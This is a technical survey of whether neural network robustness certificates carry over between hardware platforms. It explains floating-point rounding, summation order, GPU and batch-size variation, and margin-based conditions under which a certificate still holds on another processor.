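# Whether neural network robustness certificates carry over from one hardware platform to another

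## What a robustness certificate promises and how processors round

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no small change to an input can change the class that a neural network assigns to it. Interest in such proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the network puts them in another class. Most certificates concern the network as a mathematical function, computed with exact real numbers. Processors, however, round the result of nearly every operation, and a server's graphics processor (GPU), a laptop and the chip in a car can round at different points in the same calculation. A developer who certifies a network on one machine and runs it on another needs to know whether the proof still applies, which depends on what the proof covers and how the rounding works.

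### Classifiers, margins and certificates

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and computes one score for each class. Its answer, F(x), is the class with the highest score. The ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs whose distance from x is at most ε. A certificate for x at radius ε is a proof of this statement:

for all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x)

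The double bars stand for a distance, which can be measured in different ways. Some methods limit the largest change to any single pixel. Others limit the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that a Euclidean radius of 1 allows one pixel to change by its full range of 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels to change by 8 levels each.

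In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) call the property in the formula local robustness because it concerns the area around a single input. No useful classifier has this property at every input, because some inputs always lie so close to the boundary between two classes that the property fails at any useful radius.

Most methods work with margins instead of classes. The margin against a competing class is the score for the class predicted at x minus the competitor's score. If every margin stays above zero throughout the ball, the prediction cannot change and the certificate holds. Certifying an input therefore means proving a positive lower bound on each margin over the infinitely many inputs in the ball.

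Even thorough testing cannot replace the proof. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the example of a handwritten eight. A standard attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no misclassified image within the radius, but an exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a two.

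A verifier is a program that tries to produce certificates. It is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and complete if it certifies every input that is. Cohen and colleagues call complete methods "exact". They call methods that are sound but incomplete "conservative", because they may decline to certify a robust input. For the most popular architectures, complete verification is NP-complete, as Manino, Farias and colleagues note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), so no known algorithm is fast on every case. A program that certifies nothing is sound but useless, so researchers also report verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies. Leino and colleagues reached 63% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

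### Three families of certificate

Bound propagation handles all inputs in the ball at once. In the simplest form, interval bound propagation, the verifier works layer by layer, computing lower and upper limits that hold across the ball for every number inside the network, including the final scores. According to Gowal and colleagues, this takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. The intervals can be very loose, because they ignore how the numbers in a layer depend on one another. Linear bound propagation accounts for some of that dependence. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, enclose each activation function, the nonlinear step that follows a layer's weighted sums, between two straight lines. Every score then lies between two linear functions of the input, whose extremes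 over a ball have a simple formula. The strongest verifiers also use branch and bound. If the bounds cannot settle a problem, these verifiers split it into smaller cases and bound each one separately. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, works this way.

The Lipschitz check replaces this work with one number per pair of classes. If a margin has Lipschitz constant L, then between any two inputs it changes by at most L times their distance. If the margin at x is greater than L times ε, it cannot fall to zero anywhere in the ball. With a margin of 3, L = 10 and ε = 0.2, the margin can drop by at most 2, so the input is certified. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, derive L by multiplying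 together the most that each layer can stretch a distance. That product usually overstates how fast the margin can change, so the method works well only on networks trained to keep the product small. The check takes milliseconds, and it now works on large models. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks of two billion parameters with verified robust accuracies on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 22.4% at a radius of 1.

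Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier from the one that the developer trained. Given a network F, the smoothed classifier's answer at x is the class that F returns most often when random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x. Suppose F returns that class with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed answer then stays the same for every input closer to x than σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this distance is about 0.64. The theorem places no conditions on F, so it applies to networks of any size. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier runs F on many noisy copies of x and derives a lower limit on p that is correct with a high, chosen probability. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. With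 this probabilistic guarantee, Cohen and colleagues already reached 37% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 in 2019, well above the figure that Hu and colleagues reached with a deterministic guarantee in 2026.

### Rounding

Nearly all networks run in floating-point arithmetic. A floating-point number is a significand with a fixed number of binary digits, multiplied by a power of two. The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two, so they are densest near zero. When the exact result of an operation falls between two neighbours, processors usually round it to the nearer one, or, in a tie, to the one whose significand ends in the binary digit 0.

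The standard way to describe the resulting error is relative. Write fl(a + b) for the sum that the processor computes. Then

fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

The constant u, the unit roundoff, depends only on the number format and the rounding rule. The same limit holds for subtraction, multiplication and division, provided the result is neither too large for the format nor too close to zero. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists the values for the three common formats. The last column of the table follows from the digit counts.

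| Number format | Binary digits in the significand | Unit roundoff u | Smallest positive whole number that the format skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) | 2,049 |
| float32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) | 16,777,217 |
| float64 | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ (about 10⁻¹⁶) | 9,007,199,254,740,993 |

Mainstream machine-learning libraries use float32 by default. A rounding error of six parts in a hundred million is harmless in one operation, but it can become large relative to the result when a calculation subtracts two large numbers that nearly cancel.

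*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as an example. Worked from left to right, the first step should produce 16,777,217, which float32 cannot represent. That number lies exactly halfway between two representable neighbours, so the tie rule rounds it to 2²⁴, and the subtraction leaves 0. Float64 can represent the intermediate value, so the answer there is 1. If the terms are reordered as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the large numbers cancel first and both formats give 1. The single rounding in the float32 calculation stayed within the limit u, but its error of 1, though small relative to 2²⁴, was as large as the correct answer. The paper shows that float64 results depend on order in the same way when 2⁵³ replaces 2²⁴.

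A processor's result depends on the number format and also on the summation order, meaning the order and grouping in which it adds the terms. This matters for neural networks because each layer consists mostly of long sums of products. A parallel processor splits such a sum into pieces, adds up each piece separately and then combines the partial sums. *CertiSum* (2026), a paper on training networks identically across platforms, points out that any change in the summation order may change the bits of the result. Software libraries choose the order for speed, based on the matrix shapes and the processor model, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the order need not be the same on two GPU architectures.

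Repeating a calculation on one machine does not show whether another processor would return the same result. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can audit on ordinary hardware, distinguishes determinism, where one machine in one environment returns the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different hardware returns the same result bit for bit. Many frameworks offer a setting for determinism, but it does not ensure reproducibility.

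### One proof, several functions

Rounding can also destroy a property that a function provably has. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use as an activation function. In real arithmetic SoftSign never decreases, but in float32 its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at 15.0000029, because the denominator rounds up. These results don't contradict each other, because the real and float32 versions are different functions with the same formula.

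The same is true of a whole network. The real-number network is the function that the weights define when it is computed without rounding. The executed network is what a given platform computes from those weights. The platform includes the processor, the libraries, their settings and the batch size (the number of inputs processed at once). On some platforms the summation order varies from run to run, so Szász and colleagues treat the executed network's output there as the set of all possible results.

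This makes the word "sound" ambiguous unless one specifies the network. A verifier also runs on a processor, so its own arithmetic rounds, and careful authors guard against that. Tobler and colleagues compute with exact fractions, while other verifiers round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. These precautions make a verifier sound for the real-number network, but they do not account for rounding when the network itself runs. Szász and colleagues argue that, as a result, the field has mostly verified the wrong object. One cannot simply rerun the same proof on the executed network either. Murray observes that the executed network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are.

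The organisers of VNN-COMP faced this difficulty when deciding which counterexamples to accept. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues chose one version of the program ONNX Runtime, running on a CPU, as the reference. A counterexample counts as a refutation only if the scores computed there violate the property with no error allowed. If the violation appears only after allowing an error of 10⁻⁴ in the scores, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but the organisers do not use it against another tool's proof. They describe the rule as a compromise and concede that for inputs very close to a boundary, any verdict depends on the implementation.

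A robustness certificate is a statement about one function. Two platforms loaded with the same weights compute slightly different functions, and in general neither matches the network as defined in exact real arithmetic. How far apart can those functions be before a proof about one no longer holds for the other?

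## How much the same network's outputs differ between processors

In float32, two processors running the same network usually agree on all but the last few digits of every score, and they rarely assign different classes. Bit-for-bit agreement is much less common. In the most comprehensive measurement at the time, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023, *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*) ran trained image classifiers with one version of TensorFlow on 75 platforms, 64 with CPUs and 11 with GPUs. They checked whether the final probabilities matched exactly and found up to 26 different results for a single model and input.

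The CPUs alone produced between 3 and 16 different results, depending on the model, though each CPU always repeated its own result. The GPUs differed so consistently that each could be identified from its output. Of the 99 GPU outputs in the study, 39 were not repeatable on the same hardware.

### Vector width, core count and fused operations

A vector instruction applies one operation to several numbers at once. A 256-bit instruction handles eight float32 values and a 512-bit instruction handles sixteen, so one CPU may build eight partial sums where another builds sixteen, which changes the order of summation. Schlögl and colleagues ran one network on nine generations of Intel and AMD processors, with two cores each, and got five different results. These differences corresponded to the vector instructions that each processor supports. Intel's Skylake and Cascade Lake agreed with each other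 but not with the newer Ice Lake. The researchers could not trace the differences to a single instruction because several of these processor features always occur together.

The number of cores affects the output because a CPU divides the work among them. With more cores, each piece is smaller, and eventually it is too small for the widest vector instructions. The number of different results fell from five at two cores to three at sixteen. Two servers with the same type of processor can also produce different outputs if they have different numbers of cores. With the network converted to float16, AMD's Rome processors fell into three groups according to core count.

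A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c with one rounding at the end, whereas separate multiply and add instructions also round the product before adding c. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. Separate instructions round it to 1.02 and return 0, while the fused instruction returns the correct answer, 0.0001. The floating-point standard fixes the result of a fused operation, so two processors that both use it on the same numbers get the same bits, but their results can differ if only one of them uses it.

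### Convolution algorithms and matrix units

Image networks spend much of their time on convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image and compute a weighted sum at each position. Software can do this in several ways:

- The direct method computes each sum as the definition gives it.
- Matrix multiplication copies patches of the image into a large matrix and multiplies that by the weights.
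- Winograd's method transforms the patches and the weights to save multiplications.
- The Fourier method converts both to frequencies, where a convolution becomes an ordinary product.

Matrix multiplication, Winograd's method and the Fourier method give the same convolution in exact arithmetic, but the Winograd and Fourier transforms introduce rounding errors of their own. No method is always fastest, so GPU software times them for each layer just before the first run and uses the fastest. Schlögl and colleagues traced most of the differences between GPUs to this choice. Two NVIDIA GPUs, a GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070, gave identical intermediate results until the last three convolutions, where the GTX 1650 switched to Winograd's method and the RTX 2070 kept using matrix multiplication.

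Choosing algorithms by speed also explains why the same GPU can give different results on different runs. The software times each candidate only once, so a busy connection to memory can change which one it picks. On an NVIDIA P100, 33 runs with the same network and input used six different sequences of algorithms and gave four different results. TensorFlow has a setting that replaces the timing with a fixed choice, but GPUs support different sets of algorithms, so the setting does not make results match across GPUs.

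The way GPUs multiply matrices also varies. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues searched for the fastest way to multiply matrices of nine shapes on an NVIDIA A100, an L40S and an H100. The search produced the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three of the shapes. When they repeated the search on one GPU, the result changed for one shape.

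Recent GPUs also have dedicated matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that software can decide how to chain their operations but cannot change the summation order inside a single operation. That order differs between hardware generations. Cooper and colleagues add that the units cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, as standard arithmetic does, and that NVIDIA does not document the details. Even a program that nominally runs in float32 may use tensor cores in a mode that first shortens the inputs to float16's number of significant digits.

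Cooper and colleagues measured the combined effect by multiplying identical float32 matrices on the three GPUs with NVIDIA's standard library. None of the seven test cases gave bit-identical results on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88–99% of the output values differed, but the largest difference in each case was 0.3 to 5 millionths of the output's scale.

### Sums with no fixed order

Some GPU programs let each group of threads add its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on scheduling and can change from run to run. Programmers use this method for speed, although the gain may be small. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility*, timed sums of about four million float64 numbers. The unordered method was fastest on the NVIDIA GPUs, but on a V100 it beat one ordered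 alternative by less than 0.2%, and on a newer GH200 by up to 7.8%. On an AMD GPU, an ordered method was fastest.

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, measured how far a classifier's decision can shift when the order of addition varies. They first tested a classifier that checks only whether a sum of 1,000 terms is at least zero, so the true sum is zero for an input exactly on the boundary. They built the sum to have only 1,000 distinct orders and computed all of them in float64. The results ranged over about ±3 × 10⁻⁹, compared with about ±0.9 × 10⁻⁹ in 1,000 ordinary runs on an H100.

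They then moved the input away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹². Once it was 2,400 steps away, no order could change the class. In the ordinary runs, the changes stopped at 700 steps, so someone who relied on repeated runs would have put the safe distance at less than a third of its true value.

The authors also tested graph neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, whose standard PyTorch implementation adds numbers in no fixed order. They combined small adversarial changes to the input with changes to the summation order. Ordinary reruns hardly affected average accuracy, but a search for harmful orders found additional errors, and other work running on the same GPU could make some errors recur reliably. The authors conclude that robustness tests that ignore the order can overstate accuracy by up to 4.6%. This figure is rough because accuracy varied among their 100 trained networks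 by about as much as it dropped in the tests. They also assumed that any order can occur, and their search may miss the worst one.

Unordered sums do not affect every network. Schlögl and colleagues ruled them out in their image classifiers because every result was repeatable after they controlled for the other causes.

### Batch size

Libraries choose the summation order based on the matrix shape, which includes the batch size, so an input can get slightly different scores when it shares a batch with others. This variation comes from the software and is not an unavoidable result of rounding. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that changing the batch altered 0.19% of a language model's choices of the next token (a word or part of a word) on NVIDIA's CUDA software. The same operation on Apple's Metal gave bit-for-bit identical results.

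Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, tested such changes on 180 text classifiers they had trained, based on the language models BERT and GPT-2. They compared each classifier's predictions before and after the change. Changing the batch size moved no probability by as much as 0.001 percentage points in float32, but it moved one prediction's probabilities by 56.7 percentage points in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 binary digits in its significand. The table gives the share of predictions whose class changed. Its second and third rows each cover only one of the two kinds of classifier built on each language model.

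| Change | BERT-based classifiers | GPT-2-based classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in float32 | 0 of 226,104 (BERT and GPT-2 together) | |
| GPU to CPU, same number format | 0 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| float32 to bfloat16 | 0 of 192 | 2 of 192 |
| GPU in float32 to CPU in 8-bit integers | about 0.3% for one kind, 2% for the other | about 2% for one kind, 5.6% for the other |
| Amount of padding | 0 of 176,778 | 35,591 of 176,778 |

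The GPU-to-CPU comparison covers only one pair of machines, but it suggests that the 8-bit integers, rather than the new processor, caused most of the changes in the fourth row.

### Changes to the input or the weights

Padding, the last row of the table, has by far the largest effect. Texts in a batch have different lengths, so software fills the shorter ones with blank tokens. The GPT-2 classifiers had these blanks on the left, which moved every real token to a later position. GPT-2 adds a learned set of numbers for each position, so the effect came from a changed input, not from rounding. Kasa and colleagues removed it by counting positions from the first real token, both in training and in use. None of 25,986 comparisons then showed a changed class.

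In *DeltaNN*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) ran three image classifiers on four GPUs, ranging from a phone-class chip to a server card. Changing the GPU or the compiler's optimisation level altered no labels, but converting a network from one software framework to another changed up to 100% of them. In one conversion that changed 4% of labels, they found that the conversion tool had altered the weights by 0.0003 on average. Restoring the original weights removed every disagreement.

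A comparison between platforms can also pick up differences unrelated to hardware. Cooper and colleagues found that one language model's standard prompt included the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts. This accounted for apparent disagreement between GPUs on up to 37.6% of problems.

A certificate applies to particular weights and a particular input. If a conversion tool changes the weights, the certificate does not cover the converted network, however precise the arithmetic. Padding that shifts the tokens can also move the input outside the certified ball.

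### Small margins

If two platforms differ only in their arithmetic and no score differs between them by more than η, an input whose margin is greater than 2η must receive the same class on both. This is because the winning score can fall by at most η and a competitor's can rise by at most η, so the margin shrinks by at most 2η. Kasa and colleagues prove this and a similar rule for probabilities.

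The condition also helps catch mistakes. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) illustrates a changed prediction with scores of 2.31 and 2.29, and attributes the change to a deviation of 0.0002. A deviation that small cannot close the 0.02 gap between the scores, and in the example the second score rises by about 0.02. In the paper's experiments, float16 and bfloat16 changed the outputs but never the prediction.

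When Kasa and colleagues changed the batch size for text classifiers running in bfloat16, 30.6% of predictions with margins below 0.01 changed class, compared with 0.18% of those with margins of at least 0.25. Changes caused by padding did not follow this pattern, and some occurred even at margins above 4.

Finding that few predictions on test data change between processors gives only limited reassurance about certificates, because ordinary inputs seldom lie very close to the decision boundary. A certificate covers every input within its radius, and if that radius is close to the largest possible, some of those inputs lie almost on the boundary. An attacker can search for such inputs. Schlögl and colleagues report that they did this in earlier work, constructing synthetic inputs that different platforms classify differently.

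### How small differences grow

Differences can build up within a network. Schlögl and colleagues found that the results of a convolution agreed to fewer digits as the number of multiplications rose. But ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, often brought the results closer together. Longer inputs can also increase the differences. Kasa and colleagues tested a classifier that adds up a score for every token, comparing its outputs in bfloat16 at batch sizes of 1 and 32. As the reviews it classified grew from 32 to 256 tokens, the largest difference in a score rose from 0.41 to 1.53.

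Language models that generate text amplify differences much more, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Once two platforms produce different tokens, every later token is computed from different text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested models on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always taking the most probable token. For one 7-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the answers diverged in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32. In one case, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second put "have" ahead by 0.01 percentage points.

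Changing the number format can change a network's outputs even on one GPU. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching between bfloat16 and float16 changed the outputs for 49–100% of prompts.

Cooper and colleagues compared the margins in generated text with the shifts between GPUs. The typical margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but about 1% of tokens had margins below 0.1. In bfloat16 the median shift between GPUs was 0.063, and between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the three GPUs. In float32 the median shift fell to between 0.00002 and 0.00004, and at most 0.51% of problems produced different text.

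Even if each token has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a 2,000-token answer has about an 86% chance of containing at least one change. Higher precision lowers the rate but doesn't bring it to zero. Cooper and colleagues found that reducing the shift tenfold reduces the number of changed tokens roughly tenfold. A classifier makes one decision per input and doesn't feed it back into the network, so the divergence rates for generated text greatly overstate the risk to an image classifier's certificate.

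### Recomputing uncertain predictions

Since rounding changes only predictions with small margins, a system can run quickly by default and recompute the doubtful cases on a reference platform. Kasa and colleagues tried this with a GPT-2 classifier. The fast version used bfloat16 with batches of 32, and the reference used float32 with one text at a time. They used 547 texts to choose a cutoff for the gap between the two highest probabilities, then tested it on another 1,274. Recomputing the 22% of test predictions below the cutoff caught all 44 disagreements between the two versions. They tested only one classifier and warn that they had too few disagreements to set the cutoff reliably.

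When a language model's margin was small, Du and colleagues recomputed only its last layer in float32. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22–36 percentage points, but many outputs still differed. Recomputing the last layer cannot undo rounding differences from earlier layers.

In principle, a system could preserve a certificate by rerunning the whole network on the reference platform whenever the faster platform's margin is small. Suppose the certificate covers the network as executed on the reference platform, and η is a proved limit on how much any score differs between the two platforms for inputs in the certified ball. The system accepts the faster platform's answer if its top score exceeds the next by more than 2η, and otherwise returns the reference answer. Every input in the ball then receives the certified class. A cutoff fitted to test data does not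 guarantee this, because an attacker may find an input with a larger difference than any in the tests.

Proved limits, however, are much larger than the differences that occur in practice. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured float32 rounding errors on four types of GPU. For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the errors in individual operations were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds. A system with a guaranteed cutoff would therefore have to recompute many predictions that the two platforms agree on.

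## What it means for a certificate to carry over

Suppose a certificate names class c for an input x at radius ε. The phrase "certified robust" could then stand for any of four claims:

- The real-number network assigns c to every input in the ball.
- The executed network on one platform assigns c to every input in the ball that the platform can represent.
- The executed networks on all platforms in a named set do so, for example on three models of GPU with the same software.
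- The executed network does so on every run, on a platform whose results vary between runs.

A certificate carries over from platform A to platform B if B also assigns the label c to every input in the ball. It is not enough for B to give every input the same label. If A labels every input in the ball a cat and B labels every one a dog, the network is robust around x on both platforms, but A's certificate is false on B.

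A network can be robust in real arithmetic without being robust on a given platform, and vice versa. When the real margin is only slightly positive, rounding can push the executed margin below zero. Conversely, the real-number network may misclassify only inputs that the platform cannot represent, so the executed network never receives them.

VNN-COMP mixes the two claims, since most of its tools reason about the real-number network, while its organisers judge counterexamples by running the network. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues point out, one tool's proof and another's counterexample could then both count as correct. The 2026 reference software runs on the CPU of whichever server type each team chose. Ten tools used a server with 32 virtual processors and three used one with 64. The number of cores can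 change a network's output, so the official reference arguably runs on two different platforms.

A counterexample found on platform A also shows that the network is not robust on A, but the network may still be robust on B. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) therefore suggests research into counterexamples that work across different hardware.

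The ambiguity arises even within one software library. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) note that the usual definition of robustness does not specify the network down to the bit. They therefore treated five PyTorch implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for NVIDIA GPUs, as candidate definitions and tested each separately. They recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results hold for.

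### Soundness when results vary

Szász and colleagues give a definition that covers platforms with varying results. Let N_B(x′) be the set of all score lists that platform B can produce for the input x′. The executed network on B is robust at x if

for every representable x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and every y in N_B(x′), the highest score in y belongs to c

A verifier is sound for the executed network on B if it issues a certificate only when this statement is true. If a platform always produces the same output for the same input, each set has one member and the definition reduces to ordinary robustness on one platform.

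A wrong class breaks the guarantee even if it appears only once in a million runs. This standard is sensible because an attacker may be able to make a rare summation order occur often.

The sets must include every source of variation that the operator does not control, such as thread scheduling, and these sources can include the other inputs in a batch. Some 8-bit systems choose their scale, the factor that converts numbers to integers, from the largest value in the batch. Kasa and colleagues found that, in batches of 256, changing only the other texts changed about 3.7% of labels for one kind of classifier. A certificate for such a system would have to hold whatever the other inputs in the batch are.

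Szász and colleagues prove that several common verification methods do not meet this definition. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) reports two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, designed to handle changes in summation order. The work was still being prepared for publication in February 2026.

### The transfer condition

Write m_A(x′) for the margin of c over a competing class when A runs the network on x′, and m_B(x′) for the same margin on B. Suppose that for every x′ in the ball

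m_A(x′) ≥ μ and |m_A(x′) − m_B(x′)| ≤ Δ

If μ > Δ, then B assigns c to every input in the ball, because

m_B(x′) ≥ m_A(x′) − Δ ≥ μ − Δ > 0

The same argument works for each competing class, so c has the highest score on B. If B's results vary between runs, Δ must cover every possible run. For a named set of platforms, Δ must cover the one that differs most from A.

The condition compares margins because the earlier 2η rule, which bounds the change in each score, can overestimate the risk. If B raises every score by 0.3, the margins stay the same, but the 2η rule allows for a margin change of 0.6. Kasa and colleagues therefore give a sharper rule that subtracts the smallest change in any score from the largest, which cancels any shift common to all scores.

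A direct limit on the difference between two processors is rarely available. Error analysis can instead provide a deviation bound, which here is a proved limit E on how far an executed margin can lie from the real-number network's margin m. Researchers calculate E from the weights, the number format and the size of the inputs. If both platforms satisfy the bound throughout the ball, then

|m_A(x′) − m_B(x′)| ≤ |m_A(x′) − m(x′)| + |m(x′) − m_B(x′)| ≤ 2E

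so Δ is at most 2E. The bound also requires that no intermediate result becomes too large for the format. In float16 the largest finite number is 65,504, and a network that exceeds it returns infinities, for which no E exists. Murray therefore proves that overflow is impossible throughout the ball as part of computing the bound.

If E = 0.006, then Δ = 0.012. If A's margin is at least 0.05 throughout the ball, B's margin is at least 0.038 and the certificate carries over. If the proof for A guarantees only 0.01, B's margin could be as low as −0.002, so the condition does not show that the certificate carries over. B may still be robust, because the lowest margin and the largest rounding errors may never occur at the same input. Proving that B is not robust requires an input in the ball that B misclassifies.

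If the proved margin of 0.01 instead belongs to the real-number network, B differs from that network by at most E, not 2E, so B's margin is at least 0.004 and the certificate carries over. For the same proved margin, a certificate for the real-number network therefore transfers more easily than one for another processor, and it covers every platform that satisfies the deviation bound.

Lipschitz certificates often need both deviations, because they start from a margin that a real machine computed at x. Murray's check subtracts the deviation from that margin to bound the real-number margin at x, subtracts the most that the real-number margin can fall within the ball, and then subtracts the deviation again to bound the executed network's margin. In the earlier Lipschitz example, where the margin was 3 and could fall by at most 2, this leaves 3 − 0.006 − 2 − 0.006 = 0.988. Murray applies this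 to a single platform, but the argument also works if A computes the margin at x and the last step bounds the margin on B, provided the deviation bound holds for both.

### Hard cases

Many verifiers return only a yes or no. A yes proves that the margin stays above zero but gives no useful μ, since the lowest margin could be 0.05 or 0.0000001. Jia and Rinard constructed a network whose lowest margin is 0.0000001. They also point out that multiplying the network's scores by ten million makes the scores look ordinary. The multiplication enlarges the rounding errors by the same factor, so the size of μ is meaningful only relative to Δ.

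A developer can still get a margin from a yes-or-no verifier by subtracting Δ from the constant that the last layer adds to the predicted class's score, then running the verifier again. A yes proves that the original margin exceeds Δ. Certifying a slightly larger radius doesn't prove this, because the margin could be barely above zero across the larger ball too. Jia and Rinard warn that neither adjustment gives a guarantee if the verifier's arithmetic is unsound.

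Agreement between A and B at x does not give a Δ for the ball. Jia and Rinard changed one pixel value by up to a millionth and found that the scores fluctuated erratically. No ReLU had switched on or off, so the fluctuation came from rounding. Testing every image in the ball is infeasible, because changing each pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image by at most one brightness level already allows about 10³⁷⁴ images. Murray uses measurements at x to tighten the error bound there, but bounding the error elsewhere in the ball still requires a proof.

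Equal test accuracy is even weaker evidence, because changes in opposite directions cancel. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examined probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. At the twentieth token, numerical changes moved 6,671 verdicts from one class to the other and 6,813 in the opposite direction, so the class totals shifted by only 142. A network built to have large rounding errors can also remain accurate on ordinary inputs. Murray altered an MNIST network in this way, and its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but some of its certificates became false.

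μ must be strictly greater than Δ because, if they were equal, B's margin could be zero and B's answer would then depend on how its software breaks ties. Coarse number formats make ties more likely. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so scores of 10.01 and 10.02 both round to 10. Near-ties are also more common when there are many classes. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed 0.14% of the probes' two-way classifications but 2.1% of the language model's choices among roughly 100,000 tokens.

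The two platforms may not represent the same inputs. If A uses float32 and B uses float64, B can receive inputs in the ball that A cannot, and a proof about A's executed network does not cover them. A certificate for the real-number network covers them because it applies to every real-valued input in the ball.

If B uses float16, it may have to round the input before running the network. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this changes each value by at most 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 3,072 values each, so rounding can move an input by up to 0.0135 in Euclidean distance. That is almost a tenth of the 0.141 radius Murray uses for these images. A real-number certificate at that radius would protect only inputs within about 0.127 of x, before allowing for rounding inside the network.

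Image decoding and resizing cause a similar but larger problem, because a certificate covers the array of numbers that enters the network, not the image file. Kasa and colleagues separate building this array from running the network on it, and the transfer condition applies only to the second step. If two decoders differed by one brightness level in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, the arrays would be 0.217 apart, and B's array would lie outside the certified ball.

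If the distance ρ between the arrays is less than ε, the ball of radius ε − ρ around B's array lies inside the certified ball, so the developer can apply the transfer condition at that reduced radius. If ρ is greater than ε, B's array needs its own certificate.

### Three routes to another platform

One way to carry a certificate over is to make B return exactly the same bits as A for every input in the ball. Δ is then zero, so even a yes-or-no certificate holds on B, provided it was proved for the network as A executes it. If it was proved for the real-number network, B is still as robust as A, but A's own robustness remains unproved.

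It is hard to get bit-identical results on different hardware. *DiFR* (2025) notes that GPU programs designed to give the same result at every batch size do so only while the model, the software and the device stay the same. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the weights and intermediate values to evenly spaced grids, so that every exact product or sum is a multiple of some step. If rounding errors are always smaller than half a step, each platform can round its result to the nearest multiple and recover the exact answer. With a step of 0.01 and errors of up to 0.004, for example, an exact value of 0.31 might come out anywhere from 0.306 to 0.314, all of which round back to 0.31. Restricting the values changes the network, so the restricted network needs its own certificate.

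Another route is to allow the bits to differ and prove a limit on the difference, as the transfer condition requires. Every certificate with a proved margin no greater than Δ is then lost, even if B is robust there. Measured limits are smaller and would preserve more certificates. Yao and colleagues combine proved error bounds with thresholds taken from percentiles of measured errors. That suits their purpose of settling disputes about whether someone ran a model correctly, but a percentile does not bound the error on the worst input in a ball. Proved limits also apply only to arithmetic that the analysis models. Murray's theory does not yet cover fused operators, hardware-specific GPU programs or reduced-precision accelerators, so many deployed systems fall outside it.

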